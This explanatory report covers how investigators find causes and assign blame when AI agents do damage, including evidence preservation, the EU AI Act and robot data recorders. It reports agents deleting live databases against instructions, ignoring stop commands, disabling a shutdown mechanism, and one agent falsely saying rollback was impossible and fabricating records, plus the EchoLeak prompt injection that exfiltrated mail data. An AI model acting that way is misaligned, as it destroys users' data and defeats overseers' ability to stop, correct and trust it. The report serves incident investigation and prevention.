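# Finding the cause and assigning blame when an AI agent's deployment ends in damage

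## What an investigator is asked to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, through software tools, the controls of a vehicle or the body of a robot. Agents write and run code, move money and drive cars, and sometimes they do damage by deleting data, breaking into computer systems or injuring people. An investigator has to establish what the agent did, why it did it, and which people, organisations or technical faults contributed. The methods come from air accident investigation, crash analysis and digital forensics, which is the recovery and examination of evidence from computers. Investigation of agents built on language models has barely begun. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

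### An invented case

A parts distributor uses an agent built on another company's language model to look after its servers. One evening an engineer tells the agent to free up disk space by removing test databases that nobody needs, and goes home. At 2.14 a.m. a command from the agent's account deletes the live customer database. The credentials are valid, so the database server accepts the command and logs it. The transcript, which records the sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and tool results, is mostly intact but is missing the eleven minutes before the deletion.

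The remaining evidence fits at least six explanations, all of which would leave the same line in the server log. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. It may have recognised the live database and deleted it anyway to meet the disk-space target. An attacker may have planted an instruction in one of the support tickets the agent was reading that evening. The file listing the test databases may have included the live server's address by accident. The engineer's loose instruction, together with a credential that could delete anything, may have made a loss like this likely sooner or later. Or an intruder may have sent the command using stolen credentials, in which case the agent had nothing to do with it.

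According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed PocketOS's production database and backups on 24 April 2026. PocketOS supplies software to car rental firms. Hackread's account focuses on the agent's misuse of a root API token, a credential with full powers, and on security flaws at the hosting company Railway. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to the decision to give an agent any access to production. Both accounts rely on reports from PocketOS's founder, whose company had deployed the agent.

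In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The plausible causes they list include poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a model update and a weak check on the transaction tool. Each cause is in a different part of the agent, often under a different company's control.

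### What an agent consists of, and what each part records

The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the machine. The deployer is whoever sets the agent to work and gives it instructions, tools and permissions. The scaffolding is the code between the model and the tools, which assembles the model's inputs, passes its actions to the tools and returns the results.

| Part | What it can record | What may be absent |
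|---|---|---|
| Model | Model version; chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts) | The full reasoning, where the provider returns only a summary |
| Scaffolding | The transcript; logs of each run | The complete input the model received at a given moment |
| Tools | Calls, results, error codes; the logs of outside servers | The state of the tool before and after the action |
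| Instructions | The user's messages, with sender and time | The system prompt (standing instructions for every use) in force at the time |
| Permissions | Configuration files and their backups | Which tools the agent could use in a particular run |

Much of this comes from Gruber and Hilgert's work on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The transcript was by far the richest source. But OpenClaw does not store the full context it assembles for the model, and the transcript does not record edits a user makes directly to the agent's memory files. Other products keep less. An earlier study of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, which Gruber and Hilgert cite, recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool use.

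They also found that identical requests could leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of standing tasks. Even an investigator who recovered every input would therefore not have a single explanation for the agent's choice. The next section covers which records to secure first.

### The candidate explanations

An investigator has four broad explanations to consider: the agent's own conduct, a hostile third party, an environmental accident, and the deployer's instructions or set-up.

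The agent's own conduct covers harm that arises from how the agent read its situation or what it chose to do. A hostile third party is an outsider who deliberately steers, impersonates or sabotages the agent or its surroundings. The planted support ticket would be steering of the kind usually called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The stolen credential would be impersonation. An environmental accident arises from tools, data, permissions, infrastructure or physical conditions with no attacker involved, as with the wrong address in the distributor's file.

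The deployer's instructions or set-up cover what the organisation told the agent to do and what it allowed. Gruber and Hilgert offer a useful scale that classes each action as directly instructed, derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The engineer plainly instructed the agent to delete test databases. The choice of this database was at most derived by interpretation, and because eleven minutes of the record are missing, it should be classed as indeterminate.

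The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A credential with excessive permissions is part of the set-up if the deployer knowingly chose it, but looks more like an environmental accident if the hosting company's documentation understated what the credential could do.

Several explanations can be true together. Text planted in a ticket has no effect unless the agent reads it and treats it as an instruction. An agent that treats any text as an instruction may work for months without harm until somebody plants some. Even together, the planted text and the agent's flaw can't lead to a deleted database without a credential that permits deletion. If any one of the three had been missing, the distributor would still have its customer records, so no single one can be called the cause. The investigator can instead ask whether each factor was present and whether the loss would have happened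 without it. Because each factor was necessary, their contributions can't be divided into shares that add up to a hundred per cent.

### Misalignment and mistake

The investigator must also decide whether the agent's own conduct was misalignment or a mistake, because the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to the harm. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, about investigating models caught in a bad act, uses the same two categories but refers to the user's intent instead of the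 developer's. The distributor's agent could go against the intent of either, so misalignment here covers both.

Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive safeguards.

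An investigator cannot tell which it was from the deletion alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming cases that turned out, on closer study, to have a more benign explanation. In one that looked like self-preservation, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made this clear.

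The ten cases were picked to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, and some are less reassuring than others. In one, Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks by aggressive methods that the user would not have endorsed. Anthropic's investigation pointed to an overzealous drive to finish the job. That explanation doesn't involve malice, but if the model knew the user would object, the action is still misalignment under the definition.

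The decision therefore depends on whether the model "knew", which no log records directly. Shah and colleagues use the word broadly, to include a learned "instinctive" bias and the case of a model whose training has left it believing that some harmful action is good. Misalignment in this sense covers much more than deception. The definitions were originally meant for planning safeguards against severe future harm, and they have no category between knowing and not knowing, where criminal law has recklessness. Anthropic found misalignment in a recent borderline case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

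### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes by where they arise. It builds on research into human error in safety-critical work, particularly an aviation scheme that traces an accident from the unsafe act back to its preconditions, then to supervision, and finally to the organisation.

System factors are problems in the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to one use, and are the task definition, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does under these conditions, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. These labels describe observable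 behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the closest of the three to the harm.

In the distributor's case, scaffolding that cut off a long warning message would be a system factor, and the wrong address in the file would be a contextual factor. The agent's error was a failure of observation if it overlooked the word "live" in the database's name, and a failure of understanding if it noticed the word but thought the database was a copy of the live one.

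The framework and the list of candidate explanations serve different purposes. Ezell and colleagues designed the framework's categories to produce hypotheses and point to repairs. A planted email and an innocently broken link both count as contextual factors, although only the email has a culprit, and a cognitive error may be either misalignment or a mistake. Even a system's owner can struggle to confirm a hypothesis about the cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

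Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of record to the factors it can test. User prompts, outside content and information about tools bear on contextual factors. System prompts, scaffolding logs and change logs bear on system factors. Only the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps bear on cognitive errors, along with whatever investigators learn by running the system again. The gap in the distributor's records therefore weakens some explanations more than others. The configuration file and the credential settings are intact, but the best evidence of how the agent read its situation is gone. An investigator who forgets this will tend to find a fault in the set-up because that is where evidence survived.

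Ezell and colleagues' worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Goldman (2025) described the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. An attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot scanned the user's mail in the background, followed the instructions, extracted sensitive internal data and then hid where the instructions had come from. The user had not clicked on anything and could not trace what had happened. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers, which makes EchoLeak a hazard rather than an incident by the OECD definitions they quote.

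All three kinds of factor appear in their analysis, and each comes with something that public information could not settle:

- Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from leaving. How its defences worked, and so why they failed, was not public.
- The attacker's email sat in an inbox that Copilot could read. Which wording would set off the failure remained poorly understood.
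- Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

That last uncertainty is close to the question of whether the agent made a mistake or was misaligned. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the basic flaw was that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". This supports the explanation that Copilot failed to tell them apart, but it is an outsider's inference after three months of reverse engineering. To settle this, Ezell and colleagues would want logs showing the email as Copilot received it, the model's reasoning, and the change history of Microsoft's defences.

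### Cause, fault, liability and blame

Cause is a matter of fact. Something caused the loss if the database would have survived had that one thing been different. Deciding fault means comparing conduct with a standard. The distributor's engineer contributed to the loss by issuing a credential that could delete live data, but was at fault only if a competent engineer would have done otherwise. Legal liability is an obligation, usually to pay, that the law places on a person or an organisation. It often follows fault but does not require it. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, and in many countries even a careful manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product. Blame is a moral judgement that depends on what someone knew and could have done.

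A finding of misalignment is about cause, though people easily read it as blame. The agent owns nothing and cannot compensate anyone, so any liability falls on the distributor, the developer, an attacker or a supplier. A finding of mistake does not clear the humans either. If everyone knew that the agent made mistakes, the fault may lie in giving it the power to delete live data.

Safety investigators often deliberately determine cause without assigning blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which governs air accident investigation internationally, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in civil claims for damages. One reason for this separation is that witnesses who expect punishment say less. Another is that a search for someone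 to blame tends to end with the person closest to the event, while prevention requires finding every factor that somebody could change. AI companies face similar pressure to say less. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting incidents and sharing what they know.

A court must decide who bears the loss as well as what caused it, because if it declines to decide, the loss stays with whoever suffered it. Its findings must also withstand challenge by the losing side, which is why Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask for documented custody of evidence and reproducible results, beyond what ordinary debugging needs. When the evidence is inconclusive, the court applies the burden of proof, and in a civil case a claimant who cannot show that its account is more likely than not will usually lose. Judges may hold a gap in the records against a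 party that should have kept them. Otherwise the distributor could lose its claim against the developer because eleven minutes of records are missing. A safety investigator with the same file can record the cause as "undetermined" and still recommend a narrower credential.

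## Preserving the records and marking what is missing

The eleven minutes missing from the records may decide the distributor's case, and some of them may still be recoverable on the morning after the deletion. Whoever finds the damage has to stop the agent and preserve the evidence of what it did. After an ordinary computer intrusion, a responder can isolate the machine and examine it later. This is riskier with an agent because some of the evidence may exist only while the agent is running.

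### Stopping the harm without losing the session

A language model usually keeps no memory between steps. At each step, the scaffolding combines the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the latest tool results into one text, called the agent's context, and sends it to the model. The scaffolding holds the context in the working memory of a running program, and some products, including the OpenClaw assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied, never save it in full. If a responder kills the program, the context may be permanently lost.

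AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for people who have just learned that an agent has done harm, therefore recommends the mildest measure that stops the harm. Its measures run from the least destructive to the most:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services it uses. The program keeps running with its memory intact but can no longer act through those accounts.
2. Disconnect the machine from the network.
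3. Suspend the program, or pause the virtual machine and take a snapshot of it. Either step freezes the memory so that somebody can copy it.
4. Kill the program or cut the power. If there is time, photograph the screen first, and note the exact time and who took the decision.

Protecting people from danger takes priority over all of this. The playbook draws on public accounts of past incidents, and its publisher says it has not yet been tested in practice. The second measure has a drawback that the playbook does not mention. Most agents reach their model over the network, so the next call will fail, and some scaffolding shuts down when a call fails. A responder who can suspend the program quickly may do better to suspend it first.

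Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it. In February 2026 an OpenClaw assistant kept deleting a Meta alignment director's inbox despite repeated stop commands, until its operator killed the process at the machine. A stop command typed into the chat is just more text for the model to interpret. Killing the process may not end the incident either, since an agent can leave behind scheduled tasks, sub-agents, cloud jobs and new accounts.

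General incident plans can conflict with the need to preserve records. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists both disabling tools and rolling back to an earlier model as ways to contain an incident. Disabling tools destroys little evidence, but a rollback replaces the version under investigation, so somebody should first record which version was running and copy its configuration.

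### Copying, timing and custody

The responder then copies whatever will disappear soonest. AI Investigations puts the live session and the program's memory first, followed by the agent's local files, the model developer's records, the logs of every service the agent touched, and anything it published or sent. On the first day, the responder should ask the developer to keep its records past the usual deletion date, naming the account and period concerned. Witnesses should each write down what they remember before they talk to one another or read the agent's own account. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends preserving the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official one.

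At this stage, nobody should ask the agent why it acted as it did, because the question and answer would be added to the context the responder is trying to preserve.

The responder should record early on how far each clock is from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), before anyone corrects it. The distributor's database server logged the deletion at 2.14 a.m. by its own clock, while the times in the transcript come from the scaffolding's clock. If the two differ by a few minutes, a command that seems to fall just after the gap may have run during it. Ezell and colleagues also want logs to include identifiers for the session, user and component, so that an investigator can match entries across systems.

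A deployer that called a model by a general name such as "gpt-4" may never be able to find out which version was running. *The AI Incident Runbook* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that such a name is an alias, which the developer can point at a new version at any time.

For each copied file, the responder computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The responder then stores the copies where nobody can overwrite them and keeps a written log of who handled what, when and why. Without these steps, the other side in a lawsuit can suggest that the evidence changed after the incident.

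### What each record can test

The list below applies Ezell and colleagues' table of records and factors to the distributor's case.

| Record | Factors it bears on | Question in the distributor's case |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and outside material in the model's input | Contextual | Did a ticket contain a planted instruction? What did the engineer ask for? |
| System prompt | System | Did the standing instructions encourage deletion? |
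| Model's reasoning | All three | Did the agent take the database for a test copy? |
| Model's responses and actions | All three | Did the agent issue the command, or did an intruder? |
| Tool results | Contextual | Did the file that the agent read list the live server's address? |
| State of the tools before and after | Contextual | What did the credential permit that night? |
| Scaffolding logs | System | Did the scaffolding cut off a warning? |
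| Change logs | System | Did an update come shortly before the failure? |
| Model version and settings | All three, mainly through replay | Does the same model do it again? |
| File-system snapshots | Not in their table | Did anyone edit the agent's files outside the session? |

The last row comes from Gruber and Hilgert's method of comparing successive copies of a disk. The reasoning row needs caution because the text a model writes may not show what caused its action.

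The saved input needs to be the text that the model received. By the time a prompt reaches the model, the scaffolding may have added retrieved documents, trimmed old messages and attached further instructions. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* advises saving the final version if only one can be kept, since a replay from the full conversation would give the model text that it never saw. The record also needs the model's settings, because an investigator who replays the incident at the wrong temperature may wrongly conclude that the model has changed. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 noticeably changes the range of outputs.

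Tool results often show whether the fault was in the agent or its surroundings. Air Canada's chatbot, an example from tianpan.co, quoted a refund policy that other pages of the airline's website contradicted. An investigator could tell whether the model invented the policy or received the wrong document only if the airline had saved what the chatbot retrieved.

### Why a record is missing

The investigator should enter every gap in the timeline, with its start, its end and the reason for it. There are five common reasons.

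Some information is missing because nobody recorded it. A deployer may log only a sample of requests to save money, or log that a task finished but not the tool calls. Ezell and colleagues point out that even a complete set of browser snapshots may not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Another party's logs sometimes contain the missing information.

Other records expire. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing by default unless the law requires it. Terms change and contracts differ, so the investigator needs the terms that applied on the day of the incident. According to the blog post *When the AI lies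 to its own logs*, the relevant data expires after seven to thirty days in many deployments. If the distributor's developer kept its records for 30 days, its copy of the model calls could fill in the missing eleven minutes. It could also show that the model never issued the command, which would point to stolen credentials. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer would probably have no copy.

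Context compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier parts of a long session, creates a gap in what the agent could see and sometimes in the record too. An investigator can find what the agent lost by comparing the summary with the original messages, but only if the scaffolding kept the originals. The most widely cited explanation for the OpenClaw inbox deletion is that the compaction summary dropped the owner's instruction not to act. AI Investigations (2026) notes, however, that this is the operator's own reconstruction and that nobody else examined it.

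A full version of a redacted record may still exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports leave out personal and confidential material, while developers and deployers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. The investigator should note who redacted the record and who holds the original.

A record that looks complete can still be unreliable, because the agent or an attacker could have altered it. If an agent has permission to write to its own log, an attacker can plant text instructing the agent to suppress or falsify entries. The investigator should check whether the agent had that permission before relying on the log.

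### Gaps that someone could have chosen

Suppose a disk failure destroyed the distributor's records of the eleven minutes. The disk was as likely to fail whether the agent was confused, hijacked or idle, so the investigator has less evidence but no new reason to favour any of these explanations or suspect anybody.

Now suppose that someone, whether an employee, an intruder or the agent itself, could have deleted the missing minutes. Someone with something to hide is more likely to delete a record than someone without, so the gap is evidence. Its weight depends on who had access, whether they knew what the minutes contained, and whether they stood to gain. The section on weighing explanations shows how to calculate that weight.

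A 30-day deletion schedule removes records regardless of what is in them. But if a company learns of the damage on the first day and doesn't ask for an extension before the records are deleted, it has allowed evidence to disappear, and a court may treat that much like deliberate deletion.

Compaction removes text from the older parts of a session, where the user's original restrictions are likely to be. Nobody chooses what is lost, but the loss isn't random, so an investigator can't assume that the lost text resembled the text that survived.

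Timing can also make an accidental gap look deliberate. The distributor's engineer wanted disk space because the disk was nearly full. If the transcript was on the same disk, logging may have stopped when the space ran out and started again when the deletion freed some. The gap would then end at the moment of the deletion even if nobody hid anything. Disk-usage figures from the server's monitoring would show whether this happened.

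### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze all action. According to AI Investigations, the agent then falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible and fabricated records. It also claimed it had "panicked". As of June 2026, nobody had published an investigation.

Anyone with access could easily have tested the claim about recovery by trying the rollback. A user who believes such a claim may overwrite the data, thinking it is already gone, or let the recovery period run out.

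The claim of panic can't be tested that way. A model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible account from the text in its context, and that account may have little to do with what caused the action. AI Investigations advises investigators to treat every such statement as an exhibit and never as testimony. Although "panicked" sounds like an admission that the deletion was a mistake, it is therefore poor evidence that it was.

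Fabricated records do the most damage to an investigation. Once an agent has written false data into a system, a copy of that system no longer reliably shows what was there before. The investigator has to start from sources the agent could not write to, such as the hosting company's backups or the database server's log.

The false statement about recovery also needs an explanation. The agent may not have known that the rollback covered the database, or it may have known and claimed otherwise. To tell which, an investigator would need to see what the agent's context contained about rollbacks and whether the agent had tried one. Until then, the statement shows only that the agent's account was unreliable.

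### Logs that reveal tampering

A deployer can prevent some of these problems by sending logs to a system where the agent can add entries but cannot change them. It can also link the entries in a hash chain. Each entry *eᵢ* is stored with a hash

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash of the entry before. Changing one entry changes its hash and every later one, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the alteration. tianpan.co names AuditableLLM as a published framework that uses this construction and estimates that the core takes about fifty lines of code.

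Someone who controls the whole log can still edit an entry and recompute every hash after it, or cut off the end and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The deployer can guard against this by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside party, which protects everything up to the last deposit. A chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so it would not have exposed the Replit agent's fabrications. In the distributor's case, if the chain ran unbroken across the eleven minutes and matched a hash deposited afterwards, the scaffolding wrote nothing in that time. A broken chain would mean that entries had gone missing or changed after they were written.

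Standards are at an early stage. In 2025, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, set out common names for basic facts about each model call, including the model, the provider and the amount of text in the input. A sudden drop in the amount of input text in the middle of a session suggests compaction. OASIS Open (2025), the standards body that hosts CoSAI, announced a paper on signing machine-learning artifacts so that their metadata becomes tamper-proof. Signing helps to establish which model ran but not what happened in a session. AI Investigations reported in June 2026 that there was no standard for preserving an agent's session state, its context at the point of failure or the tool calls it executed.

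### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The AI Act's main logging duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a parts distributor's servers would probably fall under neither. The Act's "provider" is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. That company may have built the system on another company's model.

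| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider | Not yet applicable |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | Not yet applicable |
| 26 | Monitor the system, report risks and keep logs for at least six months | Deployer | Not yet applicable |
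| 73 | Report and investigate serious incidents | Provider | Disputed |
| 55 | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Applicable |

Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. It does not generally require saving the model's full input or its reasoning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who has delegated what and who is supervising. The distributor's logs might record every command without showing whether anyone was meant to be watching at 2.14 a.m.

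Providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 21, they must also give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 26(6) sets the six-month rule for deployers (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*).

Article 73 gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. AI Investigations treats this as a ban on patches, updates and clean-up, but the wording in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter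 IX* restricts only investigations. Revoking a credential to stop the harm therefore does not seem to breach it, though leaving the system unaltered is still good practice.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Article 73, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to that article. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* supports this interpretation, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates for incident reporting too.

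The wording supports the earlier date, but the central bank's reading may better describe the practical effect. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that. Nearly every system in use in December 2026 is in this group. A provider can therefore reasonably argue that it owes no Article 73 report yet, though a cautious provider would report anyway.

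The duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models is clearer. Article 55 is in Chapter V of the Act. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the amended Article 113 keeps that date. Article 55 does not require deployers to keep any records. For now, how much of a record survives at a company like the distributor depends mostly on its contracts, logging settings and any other laws that apply to it.

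## Data recorders and witnesses in robot accidents

An airliner carries a flight data recorder regardless of its operator's contracts and settings. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots and other autonomous systems carry an equivalent device that continuously records sensor readings and internal state, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield argued in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require one in every robot and in some other AI systems.

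### What the draft standard records

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents draft 0.1 of an open standard for data recorders in social robots, which work directly with people in homes, hospitals and shops. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

The recorder holds one record identifying the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and one index record with the dates of the oldest and newest entries. The remaining storage holds operational records. When it is full, each new operational record overwrites the oldest, so leaving the robot running after an accident may erase the evidence.

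| Operational field | What it stores | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder's date and time, robot's own time | Any difference between the two clocks | Yes |
| Actuator demand and actual value | What the controller asked of a motor, and what the motor did | No |
| Touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors | Readings | No |
| Camera and microphone | Still frames and sound clips | No |
| Text command and reply | What the user typed or said, and the answer | No |
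| Decision code and reason | For example "turn left", with "obstacle detected" | No |
| Battery and Wi-Fi | Charge, connection and signal strength | No |
| Checksum | A short code that reveals a corrupted record | Yes |

Recording both the commanded and the actual actuator values is particularly useful. If the controller commanded an arm to turn 30 degrees and it turned 90, the investigator looks at the motor. If the controller commanded 90, the investigator looks at the software and the sensors feeding it.

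Most fields are optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft while storing almost nothing about what the robot did. The checksum also gives little protection against tampering, because anyone able to rewrite a record could compute a new checksum to match.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) suggests sampling motors and short-range sensors once every two seconds and camera images once every ten. This is slow enough that a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres between motor records. Winfield acknowledged that the draft was incomplete and specified only the data and their format. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for much more: ideally lossless sensor recordings, a history of the controller's variables, and software for scrolling through a run afterwards.

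### Combining the recorder with witnesses

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an investigation that uses a data recorder alongside witnesses, experts and an inspection of the scene. It adopts why-because analysis, which draws a graph linking each event to the earlier events it would not have happened without. The graph also includes things that should have happened but didn't.

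In one invented example, an elderly woman named Rose slips off a chair while reaching for a high cupboard. Her care robot should detect a fall and call for help, but a neighbour finds her on the floor with the robot wandering about. The robot's data recorder shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, that its sensors were producing bad data, and that it never registered the fall. The cleaner mentions wiping the robot with disinfectant every week. With only the recorder, investigators would know that the sensors had failed but would have no reason to suspect the disinfectant.

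The graph treats Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm afterwards as separate accidents. The robot did not cause the fall. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have shortened the delay while the connection was down, because the bracelet sent its signal through the same hub.

*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes the recorder's data as another form of witness testimony. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues) reports that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for instance as shy. This is a weakness in human testimony about robots, so an interviewer who hears that the robot "wanted" to reach the kitchen needs to ask where it moved and when it stopped.

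Some robots can also explain their own actions in speech. Salvini and colleagues warn investigators not to take these explanations at face value, and the reason is the same as for a language model's account of itself. They also worry that judges will give machine evidence too much weight.

### The mock accidents

RoboTIPS, a research project based in Bristol and Oxford, tested the recorder and the process by staging accidents. The first scenario was a version of Rose's fall that used a Pepper robot. In the April 2022 pilot, only the volunteer playing the victim knew the whole story. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene, read the recorder's data and questioned the witnesses, whose testimony Winfield calls "not always reliable". They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, and according to RoboTIPS (2025), different investigators did the same in the full exercise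 that July.

The second scenario, in June 2023, involved a girl who was distressingly attached to a robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators used the recorder and the witnesses to identify the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

The third took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton that senses the electrical activity of his arm muscles and drives its elbow joints to help him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with Mike, the co-worker supervising him, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies.

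Mike goes home. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting without waiting for another supervisor. Soon after, a colleague finds him unconscious on the floor. Paul later says that a box fell on him, and that the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. His senior manager suspects that he was upset and made a wrong movement. The paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton was stiff.

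Volunteers played all these parts and made up their own lines. The two investigators, Carl Macrae and Jack Hughes, knew only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed six people, including a manufacturer's representative, and then examined the recorder. It was designed to store twelve values every second: four muscle readings, two signals activating the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a minor fault that day, it captured no muscle readings.

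| | Mike's fall | Paul's fall |
|---|---|---|
| What the recorder showed | No arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle | Every value dropped to zero |
| What the witnesses added | An argument and physical contact; two versions of the push | Paul worked unsupervised against advice; the exoskeleton stopped responding and went stiff |
| Conclusion | Paul might not have pushed Mike | The exoskeleton lost all power |
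| Confidence | Low | High |
| What stayed unclear | Whether Mike was pushed or tripped | What Paul's muscles were signalling |

The confidence ratings deserve some caution, because the rating for Mike's fall is "low confidence" in the first manuscript of the paper by Winfield and colleagues and "reasonable confidence" in the second, although the evidence is the same. The researchers don't disclose which version of the scuffle the actors played, so a reader can't check the finding.

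The finding of a power loss is stronger, and it was correct, since the organisers had cut the power on purpose. The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence, but the debriefing revealed that a broken recorder could also have produced them. The witness accounts support a power loss, because a recorder fault alone would not make an exoskeleton stop responding or leave it too stiff for a paramedic to move. The team recommended adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is powered up and working.

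The investigators also struggled to interpret the data without an exoskeleton specialist. They thought reading the logs first would have led to better interview questions, but warned that logs can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

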